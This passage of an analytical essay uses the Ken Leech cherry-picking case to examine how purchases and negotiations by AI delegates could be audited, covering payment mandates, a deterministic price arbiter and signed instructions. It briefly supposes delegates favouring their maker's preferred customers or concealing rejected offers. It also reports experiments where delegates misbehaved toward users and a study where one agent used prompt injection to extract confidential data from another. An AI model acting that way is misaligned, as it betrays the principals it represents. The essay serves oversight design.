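The SEC (2026) alleges that from at least January 2021 to October 2023, Leech routinely waited to assign trades until around or after the time futures markets set their daily settlement prices. Bloomberg's *Ken Leech Sued by SEC Over Alleged ‘Cherry-Picking’ Scheme* reports that this went against the firm's training. According to the 40 Act Blog, the alleged motive was that a dollar in the favoured portfolios could earn the firm about four times as much revenue as a dollar in the others, and Leech's pay depended on that revenue.

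Most of the first-day gains and losses were unrealized, because the portfolios still held the investments. These gains and losses mattered anyway, since a first-day gain made a portfolio more likely to perform well, and the firm tracked performance every day. First-day results also help an investigator because little else has had time to affect the price.

Leech settled the SEC's civil case without admitting its allegations, agreeing to a $3 million penalty that still needed court approval in October 2026. He had pleaded guilty in June to obstructing the investigation, which avoided a criminal trial on four fraud charges that prosecutors agreed to drop. Western Asset agreed to pay $100 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. So the statistics, though extreme, were not tested at trial.

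Stempel reports in *Kenneth Leech, ancien gestionnaire vedette de fonds obligataires américains, plaide coupable d'entrave* that the obstruction charge concerned Leech's statement under oath that he had an allocation in mind when he placed his orders, which prosecutors said was a lie. A written allocation would have settled the question, because an investigator can check a dated document much more easily than a memory. Similarly, a rule that an AI delegate records before signing a deal is much easier to check than one it explains only afterward.

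A written policy or a large data set helps only if someone acts on the warning signs. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Watch Monthly Takeaways for Asset Managers June 2026* (2026) reports the SEC's finding that Western Asset knew Leech's practices differed from those of its other managers but didn't take reasonable steps to detect or prevent misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ken Leech Concerns Were First Raised by Junior Wamco Analyst* (2025) reports that, according to court filings, the discovery began in autumn 2023, when one of Leech's allocations puzzled a junior analyst, who then went through the trading records with a more senior colleague.

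### Why the same test is harder for negotiators

Cherry-picking is the clearest example of regulators detecting misuse of slack from its results. Advisers make many trades, so even a small advantage on each one becomes detectable. The same person assigns trades to several accounts, so regulators can compare the favoured accounts with the disfavoured ones. Market prices also show each trade's value within a day.

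Statistics have worked less well outside cherry-picking cases. SEC Actions' *The SEC, Enforcement and Statistics* contrasts the SEC's success in those cases with its case against Yorkville Advisers over improper valuations, in which a court rejected virtually all of the SEC's claims in 2018. One likely reason is that investigators had no daily market price to show what Yorkville's investments were worth.

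Trading records also have the advantage of showing losing trades, because any security an adviser buys has to end up in somebody's account. But a negotiator can hide a rejected offer by not reporting it. If the buyer's delegate never reports C, no account shows the loss from the missing warranty.

A single buyer with one contract therefore can't use the SEC's method. A company that runs delegates for thousands of buyers has a better chance of using it, because it can compare buyers who gave the same instructions and received similar offers. It could check, for instance, whether delegates agree to higher prices with sellers that pay the company a commission. It would know the prices at once but might need years to learn what the warranties were worth.

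The closest match to cherry-picking would arise when an AI delegate buys for several principals. If it secures ten discounted machines for twenty customers, it can give the best ones to the customers its maker prefers. A written allocation, fixed before the delegate knows which machines it will get, would work much as it does for securities.

### Spending limits for AI shoppers

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to let shoppers prove what they had authorised an AI agent to buy. In the original design, a shopper who won't be present for the purchase signs a mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. Another mandate records the exact items and price. Comparing the two shows whether the agent spent more than the limit.

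But if the agent finds five products under the limit, it may choose any of them unless the shopper has also written a rule for choosing into the mandate. The mandates record only the purchase the agent made, so an auditor can't use them to check whether a cheaper or better product was available.

PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again. These choices matter more when the shopper is bound by them, and PYMNTS reports that Target and other retailers already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

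The Legal Context Protocol adds a record of the terms a merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted. It also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The record would show whether the agent accepted the non-refundable fare, but it wouldn't determine whether the agent should accept that fare. PYMNTS mentions no record of offers the agent rejected.

The pause for approval lets the shopper refuse a bad deal, but the shopper still can't compare it with alternatives the agent leaves out. In the PRESENT experiments, delegates that had to ask for consent misbehaved towards their users more often than those that didn't.

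### A price set by code

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AI agents research products but ordinary code sets the binding prices. The consumer's side submits a fixed request with a secret spending limit. Each seller's software then submits a sealed bid containing the lowest price the seller will accept, and no language model may choose this price.

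The arbiter takes the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's catalogue price, which Cognizant calls *U*. If the seller's minimum, *S*, is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter picks the price that maximises

(*U* − price) × (price − *S*)

The two brackets always add up to *U* − *S*, so their product is largest when they are equal, which puts the price halfway between *S* and *U*. In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller will accept $910, and the buyer will pay up to $1,000. The arbiter sets the price at $955. If the buyer would pay only up to $900, there would be no agreement.

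This formula binds the choice among acceptable deals, since both sides would have accepted any price from $910 to $1,000. But it doesn't complete vague preferences, because the buyer already knows that a lower price is better and the formula only divides the gain between buyer and seller. When three sellers bid, the arbiter returns three priced offers and the consumer approves one. If the offers differed in quality or cancellation terms, which Cognizant acknowledges the formula leaves out, a delegate with vague instructions would still need a rule for choosing among them.

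The arbiter also doesn't prevent either side from misstating its limit. If the seller reports a minimum of $980 instead of $910, the price rises to $990. If the buyer reports a ceiling of $920 instead of $1,000, the price falls to $915. If both misstate their limits this way, the seller's reported minimum exceeds the buyer's reported ceiling, and they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

Cognizant warns that the final price can leak private information, and in its own example the seller can work out the buyer's exact ceiling. The seller knows that it asked for at least $910 and received $955, so *U* must be $1,000. Because that is below the seller's catalogue price, it must be the buyer's ceiling. If the seller expects the same customer to return with the same budget, it could report a minimum of $999 next time.

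The formula also leaves out competition between sellers. Suppose three sellers have minimums of $910, $920 and $930, and catalogue prices above $1,000. The arbiter sets their prices at $955, $960 and $965. If they bid openly against one another, offering identical packages, the first seller could win at just under $920, saving the buyer about $35.

All the sealed bids pass through the arbiter, so it could keep the record of rejected offers that an auditor needs. Cognizant describes a receipt for the completed purchase but not an archive of losing bids. Such an archive would still leave out any seller the agents never approached.

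### Loyalty tests and signed instructions

The *Loyal Agents* training, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, targets leaks but supplies no rule for choosing among acceptable deals, so a delegate could keep every secret and still choose any of those deals. Researchers can log the offers rejected in their test negotiations, but those logs don't give a principal a record of the offers rejected in a real one.

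Anthropic may be considering something closer to a pre-committed rule. NDTV Profit, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says the company has consulted law firms about norms for AI agents that negotiate for users. One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and objectives, and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

Such a document would bind the choice among acceptable deals only if the user included a rule for choosing. "Spend no more than $10,000" only sets a limit, while "choose the deal with the highest centroid score" settles the choice if the document also fixes the scores. The signature could also help a delegate recognise false instructions from a counterpart. NDTV Profit describes a study of more than 180,000 AI negotiations by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which one agent tried to extract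 confidential information from another by prompt injection, which is text written to be mistaken for an instruction.

The reported proposal doesn't mention keeping rejected offers, which an auditor would need to check that the agent followed the signed rule. The principal would also need to control who reads the document. A seller may reasonably want proof that the agent has authority to sign, but it shouldn't see the full priority order. Signing the agent's authority and its tie-breaking rule separately would let the principal show the seller only the proof of authority and keep the rule for the auditor.
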